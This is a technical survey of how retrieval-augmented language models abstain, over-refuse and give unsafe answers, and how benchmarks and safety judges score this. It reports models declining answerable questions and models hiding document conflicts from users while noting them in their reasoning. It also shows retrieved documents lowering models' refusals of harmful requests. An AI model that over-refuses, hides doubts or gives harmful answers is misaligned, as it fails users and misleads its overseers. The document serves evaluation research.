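| Model doesn't know the answer | "How much parental leave does my company give?" with the right handbook page: answer from the page | The same question with the page on sick leave: abstain |

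The Sydney case is the difficult one to score. An assistant that may use its own knowledge should say "Canberra", while one limited to the documents should abstain. Many tests require the model to decline every question with insufficient context, so they count "Canberra" as a mistake regardless of the model's own knowledge.

Assistants can also abstain when the retrieved documents contain the answer. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions whose answers its retriever had found.

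Evaluators find out what a model knows by asking it the questions without documents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, collected 16 answers to each question, sorted the questions into four levels of knowledge and treated the top two as known. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked each question once, which takes fewer queries but can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. Guesses succeed fairly often. In *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% without documents on questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the model was trained, probably by reasoning from older features.

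Once the questions are sorted, two rates describe the model's abstentions:

$$\text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{\text{known questions declined}}{\text{known questions}}\qquad \text{proper refusal rate}=\frac{\text{unknown questions declined}}{\text{unknown questions}}$$

### When every document is irrelevant

Zhou and colleagues' study, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones, mainly using versions with about 7 billion parameters. Each question needed only one document to answer. The models received either no documents or a mixture of relevant documents and hard negatives, which the researchers found by combining keyword and embedding search and reranking the results.

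The published rates for Qwen2.5 7B give these percentages of all questions:

| Documents | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 2.7 | 57.3 |
| Ten irrelevant | 10.7 | 36.3 | 53.0 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86.3 | 0.0 | 13.7 |

When given only irrelevant documents, the model abstained much more often but gave almost as many wrong answers. Most of the new abstentions replaced correct answers. The over-refusal rate rose from zero to 35.5%, and the same figures imply a proper refusal rate of about 37%. The model was therefore almost as likely to decline a question it could answer as one it couldn't. An evaluator who saw only the overall abstention rate might conclude that irrelevant documents had made the model more honest.

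Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% confidence gives 0.25. They estimated confidence in several ways, including the share of the 16 answers that agreed with the most common one. With this last estimate, the Brier score on the English questions was 0.127 with no documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant.

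The paper concludes that irrelevant documents harm calibration, but this depends on how confidence was measured. When the model stated its confidence alongside its answer, the English score improved from 0.445 with no documents to 0.139 with irrelevant ones. These scores also leave out the questions the model declined, so each condition covers a different set of questions. Although the paper says that models generally "know they don't know" without documents, Qwen scored 0.250 on the Chinese questions under the agreement measure, no better than always claiming 50% confidence.

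### What training a model to abstain changes

Zhou and colleagues then trained the models in two ways. In R-tuning, they found questions the model got wrong and trained it to answer "I don't know" to them, without any documents. In in-context fine-tuning, they included documents in the training examples. One version used only irrelevant documents and trained the model to answer if it knew the answer and decline otherwise. Other versions used relevant documents, or both kinds, and always trained the model to answer.

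The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B in percent. The proper refusal rates follow from the other published figures.

| Training | Over-refusal / proper refusal, ten irrelevant documents | Correct answers, one relevant document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 / 37 | 86.3 |
| R-tuning | 67.8 / 76 | 79.3 |
| Irrelevant documents | 27.0 / 58 | 64.3 |
| Relevant documents | 0 / 0 | 82.7 |
| Both, always answering | 0 / 0 | 82.0 |

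R-tuning mostly made the model decline more questions of every kind. Only training with irrelevant documents clearly taught it to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and this training lowered the rate of correct answers by 22 points when a relevant document was present.

A single summary score can hide this. Zhou and colleagues' overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper refusals. With irrelevant documents, R-tuning raised it from 29.0% to 45.7%. Declining every question would have scored higher, about 49%, because about half of the questions were unknown to the model.

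When given irrelevant documents, the best-calibrated model was the one trained on both kinds of document, which never declined to answer. Its confidence still helped indicate when it was likely to be wrong, so a filter outside the model could have used it to withhold answers. Zhou and colleagues built such a filter, which checks the model's confidence without documents and how much the documents change it. It withholds an answer only if neither the model's own knowledge nor the documents seem to support one. Combined with the model trained on irrelevant documents, the filter achieved 72.9% overall accuracy.

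Thakur and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### Adding flaws to answerable questions

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that leading models had answered correctly. Language models then introduced flaws into the question or its context, following 176 editing instructions that cover six kinds of flaw at three strengths. In one example, "When did the East India Company take control of India?" becomes "When did the company take control of India?", and the context gains a sentence about the Dutch East India Company. At the lowest strength the question remains answerable, so declining it counts as an error. Four models wrote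 the edits and checked one another's work, and an edit stayed only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 test questions with one document and 1,506 with several.

The researchers tested more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to answer or give a code for the flaw. The main measure, refusal accuracy, requires the right code. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, but its score fell to 36.1% with several. The highest score with several documents was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1.

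Low refusal accuracy can mean that a model answered when it shouldn't have, or that it declined for the wrong reason. The averages across models, in percent, separate the two:

| Flaw | Answered anyway: one / several documents | Right reason: one / several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | 50.1 / 32.4 | 31.4 / 37.9 |
| Contradictory facts | 12.3 / 44.2 | 82.7 / 42.2 |
| Missing information | 11.5 / 56.9 | 88.1 / 28.7 |
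| False premise | 4.3 / 11.9 | 53.2 / 53.3 |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7 / 52.8 | 7.6 / 2.7 |
| Opinion requested, only facts given | 9.5 / 33.3 | 49.5 / 26.1 |

With one document, models almost always declined questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, but they usually gave missing information as the reason. This is a minor fault, since most users would find the response adequate. With several documents, the average model answered more than half of the questions whose key information was missing, which is much more serious. Some of those answers may have been correct and drawn from memory, since the original questions could include facts the models already knew.

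Models also declined many questions they should have answered. GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-document questions but declined over 60% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which often abstained unnecessarily but correctly abstained in every task with contradictory evidence.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 on three kinds of context. The 2,400 unanswerable contexts lack a key detail. For example, one question asks whether more people in Dallas carpooled or used transit in 2009, but the context only gives figures for 2015. In the 1,500 inconsistent contexts, two documents disagree, for example about the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*. The prompt told models to reply "unknown" or "conflict" in these cases. The section on false documents below discusses the third kind, which contains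 false statements.

Some models answered well from ordinary contexts but rarely abstained when the context lacked the answer. Phi-3 medium was right 75.8% of the time with the original contexts and 7.4% with the unanswerable ones. On inconsistent contexts, the GPT-4 models averaged 89.35% and the Phi-3 models 5.8%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to report conflicts lowered its accuracy on ordinary contexts from 90% to 85%, so an evaluator should use the same instruction for flawed and ordinary contexts. *Thomson* (2026) includes these unanswerable and inconsistent contexts in an evaluation of models for legal work.

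Muhamed and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% as OLMo models grew, and Llama 3.1 70B scored about three times as high as the 8B version. Only the Qwen models stayed low at every size. The finding on extended reasoning comes from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained less than one point from up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Ming and colleagues, by contrast, found that asking models to explain their reasoning step by step helped on both unanswerable and inconsistent contexts. A safer conclusion is that size and reasoning don't reliably produce good abstention, so evaluators need to test each model in the settings they plan to use.

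### Removing an answer from the corpus

A company can run a similar test on its own documents. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes a method and a software library, knowornot. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each. The software removes questions that are too similar, then asks the assistant each remaining question with that question and its answer left out of the corpus. If no other entry in the corpus contains the answer, the assistant should abstain, and nobody has to write reference answers by hand.

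The method depends on the entries being independent. If a removed fact follows from two others, the method will penalize an assistant for correctly inferring it.

Foo and colleagues tried the method on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. They used GPT-4o throughout and varied the instructions and documents. The basic instruction asked for sources and told the model to indicate when it found nothing relevant, while the conservative one required it to rely strictly on the context. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model abstained, followed by the percentage for which its answer was mostly incorrect.

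| Documents | Basic instruction | Conservative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 / 74.6 | Not tested |
| Whole corpus without the answer | 26.6 / 54.1 | 49.2 / 38.1 |
| Five most similar entries | 40.2 / 42.0 | 60.7 / 26.3 |

The model's wrong-answer rate on questions whose answers were missing from the corpus (w₀ in the earlier formula) therefore ranged from 26% to 75%, so this rate could differ almost threefold between two products built on GPT-4o.

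### Facts newer than the model and the corpus

Removing an entry from the corpus doesn't remove it from the model's memory. Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their retriever to pages of a Minecraft wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025 and writing 300 unanswerable questions about features documented later. Another 700 questions have answers in the older pages. They tested 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations.

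The table shows the percentage of the unanswerable questions on which each selected model correctly abstained. In the last column, the model could ask for up to two further searches. Qwen3.5 had reasoning off.

| Model | No documents | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0 | 60.3 | 45.0 |
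| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 | 36.0 | 19.7 |
| Average of all 40 configurations | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |

Without documents, GPT-5 mini abstained far more often than Gemini 3 Flash. With one search they were about equal, and with more searches Gemini 3 Flash did better. Which model is "more willing to admit ignorance" therefore depends on the number of searches.

Better retrieval sometimes made models less likely to abstain correctly. Adding query rewriting and reranking lowered the correct abstention rate for all 12 models tested, and supplying ten passages instead of five lowered the average rate for 11 models from 56.8% to 51.7%. One likely reason is that more relevant-looking passages give the model more material for a wrong answer. For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then answered it after another search returned a passage about Magma Cubes.

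The scoring also depends on what counts as abstention. When asked about copper horse armor, a new item, one model replied that no such item existed, so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as an error, because an item missing from old documents may still exist. Premise denials made up 32.4% of responses without documents and 13.8% with one search. If an evaluator counted them as abstentions, models that often respond this way, such as Qwen3.5, would look much more honest.

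Adding documents does not always make a model abstain more often, as the earlier results for Gemma with insufficient context showed. Those results came from different models, instructions and questions than the ones here, so an evaluator shouldn't assume in advance that documents will raise or lower abstention.

### When the assistant repeats a false document

Suppose a user asks whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the retrieved page names Julián Castro, and the assistant answers "Julián Castro". This answer is inaccurate but faithful to the page. Whether it is also honest depends on the assistant's knowledge and instructions.

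| Instruction | Model reliably says "Becerra" closed-book | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Use only these documents | Honest if the user will take the answer as a report of the document | Honest |
| Use the documents and your own knowledge | Not honest, because the model has good grounds to doubt the document | Honest, unless something in the document looks unreliable |

When an assistant is told to "use only these documents", its answer reports what the documents say, whether or not it is true. A lawyer who asks what a witness statement says wants this kind of answer. But developers often put the instruction where users can't see it, and someone using a customer support assistant will probably take the answer as fact. The assistant can avoid misleading either person by saying that the document names Castro and that this conflicts with other information it has.

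Benchmarks score this case differently. In the third part of FaithEval, documents support false statements, such as that wood is magnetic, and the prompt tells the model to use only the information provided. Ming and colleagues count the false answer as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without documents, but gave the document's false answer 47.5% of the time. They call the difference a gap in faithfulness, but an evaluator interested in accuracy could prefer that a model not repeat a document's false claims.

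Lai and Huang count the true answer as correct, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* accepts only an abstention.

| Response to a false document | Ming and colleagues | Lai and Huang | *Prompt-Based Abstention* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false answer | Correct | Error | Error |
| Gives the true answer from memory | Error | Correct | Error |
| Abstains | Error | Abstention | Correct |

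A model could therefore rank first on one of these tests and last on another without changing its behaviour.

The third test used three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) that were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage contained a planted false answer. Without any documents, the models got only 12.0% of these questions right, so they usually had no good grounds to doubt the passage. The result shows that the instruction gives little protection against false documents, but it is only weak evidence that the models were dishonest.

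A check that abstained when the answer conflicted with the model's closed-book answer reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%. It also reduced the share of questions answered with good documents from 79.3% to 33.4%.

Lai and Huang's experiment shows how much the instruction matters when a model can answer correctly without the passage. They wrote a true, a false and an insufficient passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One instruction let the model use both the passage and what it had learned in training, and give the answer it judged correct. Another, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was reliable and then answer from it or abstain. On events from before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer 42.7% of the time with the first instruction and 74.8% with Verify. The increase was 37.3 points on questions it had answered correctly without a passage and 13.9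 on the others. Verify also lowered its accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained more often.

Verify seems to have caused the problem by giving the passage priority over the model's knowledge, not by asking for a check. In a comparison on recent events, giving the passage priority without a check increased repetition of false answers, and adding the check brought it back down. An instruction that warned of misleading passages and gave the model's own knowledge priority recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced on the older events. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point.

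On events after its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 repeated more than 91% of the false answers in the passages under either of the two main instructions. It rarely had the correct answer in memory to compare with the passages. Even when a document contradicts a model's memory, the document may be true because it may be newer. Any test that rewards models for resisting false documents should therefore also check that they accept true ones.

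None of these scores measures whether the model tells the user about a conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured this for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They wrote false documents for 86 questions about psychology, economics and health that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. In a multiple-choice test with these and two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. On the new questions, the models chose the document's answer more often than their own.

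GPT-5.4 reported conflicts most often. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. This is stronger evidence of a lack of honesty than a wrong answer, because the model had produced the doubt and the user never saw it. For every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the correct answer.

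The models behaved differently again in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a health leaflet from a false document. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused the task when the stakes were high, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the false claim. Both approaches protect the reader, but a test that counts only abstentions would credit only the refusals. Luo and colleagues found no model that consistently became more careful as the risk increased.

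### Which scores describe the model

A disposition to abstain is a tendency that persists when the documents change. Most published abstention rates come from a single set of documents and a single instruction, so they don't measure this disposition.

| Score | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy and calibration | Describes the model with that prompt |
| Abstention rate with one retriever | Outcome of the model, documents and instruction together |
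| Repeating false documents on unknown questions | Mostly the outcome of what the documents said |
| Proper refusal rate minus over-refusal rate, same documents | Evidence of whether abstention depends on what the model knows |
| Repeating false documents without comment on known questions | Evidence of a disposition, if it persists across instructions |

The difference between the two refusal rates is useful because a model can't raise it by declining everything. For Qwen2.5 7B with irrelevant documents, the difference was about 2 points before training, 8 after R-tuning and 31 after training with irrelevant documents. This measure applies only when the model is allowed to answer from memory. If the instructions forbid that, the model should decline known questions too, and a larger difference is no longer better.

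Comparing models on this measure raises a further problem, because each model knows the answers to different questions. Luo and colleagues kept only the questions that all five models could answer, which made the comparison fair but left only 86 of their 142 suitable questions. An evaluator can report results for both the shared questions and each model's full set, and repeat the test with at least two sets of documents and two instructions. If the models rank in the same order throughout, there is a reasonable case that the difference between them comes from the models.

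## Refusal of harmful requests with different documents

Whether an assistant should abstain depends on what its documents contain, but it should decline a request for help with a violent crime whatever the retriever returns. The rate of safety refusals can still change a great deal when a system adds documents, even though it seems like a property of the model. Researchers disagree about the reason.

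An and colleagues found that retrieval made most models less safe even when the documents were harmless, and that unsafe documents reduced safety further. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, concluded that the decline in safety hardly depends on what the retriever fetches. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the documents themselves and found that the content made a large difference. An evaluator could run a safety test with any retriever if content were irrelevant, but if it matters, the retriever and the corpus are confounders in any comparison of refusal rates between systems.

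### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highest for each question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

An obvious explanation is that the retriever found harmful passages. To check this, the researchers labelled a set of five passages unsafe if at least one of them contained a harmful answer to the question. Two judge models had to agree, and a person then removed the false positives. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions with unsafe sets and 7.9% of those with safe sets. The mixture formula used earlier for wrong answers gives the overall rate:

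$$0.947\times 7.9\%+0.053\times 31.5\%=7.5\%+1.7\%\approx 9.2\%$$

Most of the increase therefore came from questions with safe documents. If the company running this system deleted every unsafe passage, the rate would fall only to about 7.9%. But the content still matters. With a corpus that produced unsafe sets for 30% of the questions, the same model with the same instruction would reach

$$0.70\times 7.9\%+0.30\times 31.5\%\approx 15\%$$

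As with wrong answers, the conditional rates might change with the corpus. Most of the unsafe sets concerned malware, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest categories without documents. Part of the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% therefore probably comes from the questions, in which case 15% is too high. But a set counts as unsafe even if four of its five passages are harmless, and a worse corpus might supply several harmful passages in the same set.

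The judges may also have missed some unsafe passages, since the manual check removed false positives but didn't cover false negatives. This is unlikely to explain the result, because if safe documents had no effect, about 24% of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe to produce a rate of 7.9%.

The table applies the same calculation to other models. The first three columns are published figures, and the last two follow from them.

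| Model | No documents | Safe sets | Unsafe sets | Overall, 5.3% unsafe | Overall, 30% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% | 32.0% |

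An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them, and the ranking stayed broadly the same. But three models in the table tied at 0.3% without documents, and their rates with documents ranged from 1.0% to 9.2%. A buyer couldn't have used a closed-book safety test to choose among the three for a system with retrieval.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones can still become less safe when a system gives them tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them, although the requests included images and none of the tools was a retriever.

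In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with BM25, an older copy of Wikipedia and three passages per question. On one set of 313 harmful instructions, retrieval raised the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 14.3% to 51.0% and that of the 14B version from 8.8% to 17.3%. When they removed the unsafe documents from the results of a search assistant built on the 7B model, its unsafe rate went from 36.3% to 35.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of safe and unsafe sets, because the filter changed the documents while the questions stayed the same.

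An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when the documents were safe. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a passage about countering climate change denial into a speech promoting that denial. In others, it added harmful details from memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suggest that safety training mostly covers direct questions, so it may carry over poorly to summarizing sources.

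### Better retrieval that changed little

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models of 3 to 7 billion parameters in assistants that could search Wikipedia or the web. On two sets of harmful requests, the models refused an average of 90% without retrieval and 71% with Wikipedia.

To find out why, the researchers built three versions of the Wikipedia assistant on Llama 3.2 3B. The simplest ran one query and read one document. Another ran four rounds of search and took ten documents from each. The last did the same with queries that software had optimized. They measured each version's recall@5 and its refusals:

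| Version | Recall@5 | Refusals compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| One query, one document | 26.7% | Clearly fewer than with no retrieval |
| Four rounds, ten documents each | 16.8% | Slightly fewer |
| Four rounds, optimized queries | 49.7% | Little change, with safety scores often slightly better |

Even a single document reduced refusals, but roughly tripling recall changed little. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

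The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. It used one small model, and the same paper shows that the effect of retrieval depends heavily on model size. On one set of harmful tasks, adding Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate of Gemma 3 1B from 82% to 24% and that of Gemma 3 27B from 91% to 70%.

The recall figures also come from HoVer, a set of ordinary factual claims to check against Wikipedia. They show that the optimized assistant was better at finding evidence about harmless subjects, but they don't show that it found more harmful material when the request was harmful. There may have been little to find, since An and colleagues found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets of documents BM25 retrieved from Wikipedia. Even if better queries had doubled that share, Llama-3-8B's rates would predict an increase of only 1.3 percentage points in unsafe answers. The margins of error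 on Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rates were between five and eight points, so the experiment could easily have missed a change as small as 1.3 points.

Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. With an embedding retriever over Wikipedia, the same Llama model refused 68% of one set of harmful requests and 36% of the other, compared with 86% and 65% in the original Wikipedia assistant. The two assistants' different software and instructions may account for some of this gap, but it is larger than the drop from no retrieval to the original assistant. The way a system retrieves documents evidently can affect refusals, even though this particular improvement in recall did not.

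### Supplying the documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the retriever from the experiment. They used 346 harmful questions in 20 categories, each with an answer in a known Wikipedia article, and tested every question in the closed-book, oracle, on-topic and random conditions described earlier. A separate model checked that the oracle articles contained at least part of the answer and that the on-topic articles contained none of it.

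The table shows the percentage of responses that conveyed the specific harmful answer. A response could do this without the safety judges labelling it unsafe, for instance if it presented the information as history.

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
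| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The oracle article raised the rate for every model, by between 31 and 67 points. This is strong evidence that content matters, but it doesn't measure how much more willing the models became. To convey the answer, a model has to attempt the question and also get it right:

$$\text{share conveyed}=\text{share attempted}\times\text{share of attempts that are right}$$

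A model that attempts a harmful question without documents may not know the answer. Llama's increase from 6.4% to 41.3% could therefore come from more attempts, better attempts or both. But Llama must have attempted at least 41.3% of the questions when it had the oracle documents.

When responses were judged for harm, the oracle condition again had the most unsafe ones for every model, and the random condition had the fewest. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, though its rate of unsafe responses was still very low.

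Qwen was the exception and gave clearly more unsafe responses than it did without documents. The table barely shows this because an answer from memory can be harmful without matching the reference. The share of responses conveying the reference answer rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, or about five questions. In one case, Qwen refused outright without documents. With on-topic articles, it stated that they lacked the information but gave harmful advice anyway. With random articles, it made the same statement and stopped.

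Harmless documents may have done so much more damage in the other experiments because both the models and the questions were different. An and colleagues included requests for persuasive or misleading text and for tailored legal and financial advice. A model can use harmless facts to write a misleading speech. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out both kinds of request and kept questions with specific factual answers. A model given an on-topic article that lacks the necessary fact can answer such a question only if it already knows that fact. An evaluator who uses only factual questions may therefore underestimate the risk from harmless documents.

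The conditions also differ in the number and length of their articles. The oracle condition had one article, while the on-topic and random conditions usually had three. For the published sample question, the on-topic articles totaled 33,864 characters and the random ones 8,261. The paper concludes that a long context alone doesn't make models unsafe, but establishing that would require random articles as long as the on-topic ones.

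### How a poor retriever makes a model look safe

When a retriever misses a harmful document, the model can't use it. The system then gives fewer harmful answers, and an evaluator who tests only the whole system may attribute this to the model's safety training.

Suppose a retriever finds the article with the answer for a share h of harmful questions and returns on-topic articles for the rest. The figures for Ministral and Llama then give

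$$\text{Ministral: } h\times 90.7\%+(1-h)\times 18.8\%\qquad \text{Llama: } h\times 41.3\%+(1-h)\times 4.3\%$$

If one company pairs Ministral with a retriever that finds the article 10% of the time, 26.0% of responses convey the harmful answer. If another company pairs Llama with a retriever that finds it 80% of the time, 33.9% do. Ministral looks safer in this comparison, although Llama gives fewer harmful answers in all four conditions. Ministral's rate is also 26.0% without documents, so its developer might conclude that retrieval had no effect on safety.

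Whether documents increase or reduce harmful answers can depend on the retriever. By the same calculation, documents would reduce Gemma 3's harmful answers if the retriever found the right article for less than about 26% of questions, and increase them otherwise. A claim that retrieval makes Gemma more or less safe is therefore incomplete without how often the retriever finds the right article.

These projections are rough, because a real retriever usually returns the article with the answer alongside others, which may distract the model. On harmless questions, the five models answered correctly 82% to 92% of the time with only the oracle documents and 20% to 33% of the time when distractors were added. A real system with a high h might therefore give fewer harmful answers than the oracle column implies, but because it failed to find the information rather than because it refused to give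 it.

Improving the retriever can lower a system's safety score without any change in the model. It can also make the system more helpful, because a better retriever also finds the answers to harmless questions. An evaluator should report the share of harmful questions for which the retrieved context contained a harmful answer, and give the unsafe rate separately for those questions and the rest.

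### Disagreement between safety judges

Refusal studies depend on judges, and the judges don't always agree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and counted a response as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of responses on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than chance. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, and the other two pairs had 0.47 and 0.48.

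LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of responses and WildGuard 19.6%, so they would agree on about 72% of responses by chance. A kappa of 0.66 implies that they agreed on about 90%. The remaining 10% is large compared with the 17.4% of responses that the majority vote labelled unsafe.

The judges' disagreement varied by topic. For questions about financial crime, LlamaGuard flagged 17.2% of responses, WildGuard 23.0% and ShieldGemma 0.8%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so fraud largely falls outside them. An evaluator who relied on ShieldGemma alone could therefore conclude that a banking assistant is almost perfectly safe. The trends across document conditions were similar for all three judges, so comparing conditions under one judge is safer than comparing rates from studies that used different judges.

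The earlier advice to check the judge in each retrieval condition applies here too, because a plain refusal is easy to label, but a long summary of an article about a crime may be harmful or merely descriptive. An and colleagues found that their judge agreed with another judge 85% of the time, so some of the rise in harmful responses with documents could come from those responses being harder to judge.

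### Unwilling or unable

A model may decline a harmful request because it is unwilling to help (a safety refusal) or because it is unable to (an abstention). *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals in a similar way and places missing information under "cannot". Only unwillingness is evidence that a model is safe, since an unable model can become able as soon as the retriever finds a better document.

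Indira Saravanan and Fraser used an LLM judge to separate ethical refusals from responses that cited missing information. The latter generally became more common with on-topic articles and more common still with random ones. For example, Phi refused one question about violence on ethical grounds when it had no documents. Given articles about gardening, it replied that they didn't cover the subject. A test that counts refusals would score both responses the same, but the second doesn't show whether Phi would have answered from a more relevant article.

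| Response to a harmful request | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Declines because it is harmful | Unwilling | Unwilling |
| Reports that information is missing | Misread the documents or avoided the question | Unable, willingness unknown |
| Gives the harmful answer | Unsafe | Unsafe, using its memory or harmless material |

Some responses give both reasons, and others apologize for missing information before answering anyway. The judge agreed with human annotators in about 85% of cases, and in most of the disagreements the humans thought the response wasn't a refusal. An evaluator should therefore first record whether the response contains harmful information, and classify the reason for declining only if it doesn't.

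Other studies deal with this distinction indirectly. Yu and colleagues use two sets of harmful requests, and their scoring guide for one set gives five points to a refusal with a clear ethical reason and four to a refusal without one. A response that mentions only missing information therefore loses a point but still scores far above a harmful answer.

A model can seem safe because it is bad at using documents, as the results for Gemma-7B suggest. An and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to 3.4% of harmful questions without documents and about 2.9% with them, so retrieval didn't seem to make it less safe. They then asked the models 445 harmless questions, each with five passages that included the answer. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages weren't relevant. The other ten models answered at least 63.6% correctly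 and declined at most 4.7%. Gemma probably declined many of the harmful questions, too, because it misjudged the passages as irrelevant.

A test like this should accompany any safety score for a system with retrieval. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models, and all of them passed, answering at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when given oracle documents. Poor reading therefore can't explain most of their refusals. The models that were best at harmless questions also tended to convey fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70). With only five models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a capable reader must be less safe.

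Refusals due to missing information and refusals for safety may not be fully separate inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two share some internal features and differ most sharply in the final layers. A developer who trains a model to admit missing information more often should therefore check whether its safety refusals change too.

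### The instruction as a second confounder

An and colleagues changed the instructions along with the documents, so the rise from 0.3% to 9.2% is the combined effect of the passages and the new wording. A model told to answer from documents might treat a harmful question as a reading exercise even if the documents were irrelevant.

When the researchers let the models add their own knowledge to the documents, keeping the rest of the wording as similar as possible, the unsafe rates hardly changed. This shows that the ban on outside knowledge didn't cause the rise. However, both instructions still told the model to use documents, and both came with relevant passages.

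Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that instructions matter. They added instructions for the assistant to consider safety before searching and to check its answer afterwards. With the Wikipedia assistant, the average refusal rate across the five models and two sets of harmful requests rose from 71% to 79%, recovering about two fifths of the drop from the 90% rate without retrieval. However, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on one of the sets fell from 85% to 76%. The added instructions could also have changed the queries, and therefore the documents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions either.

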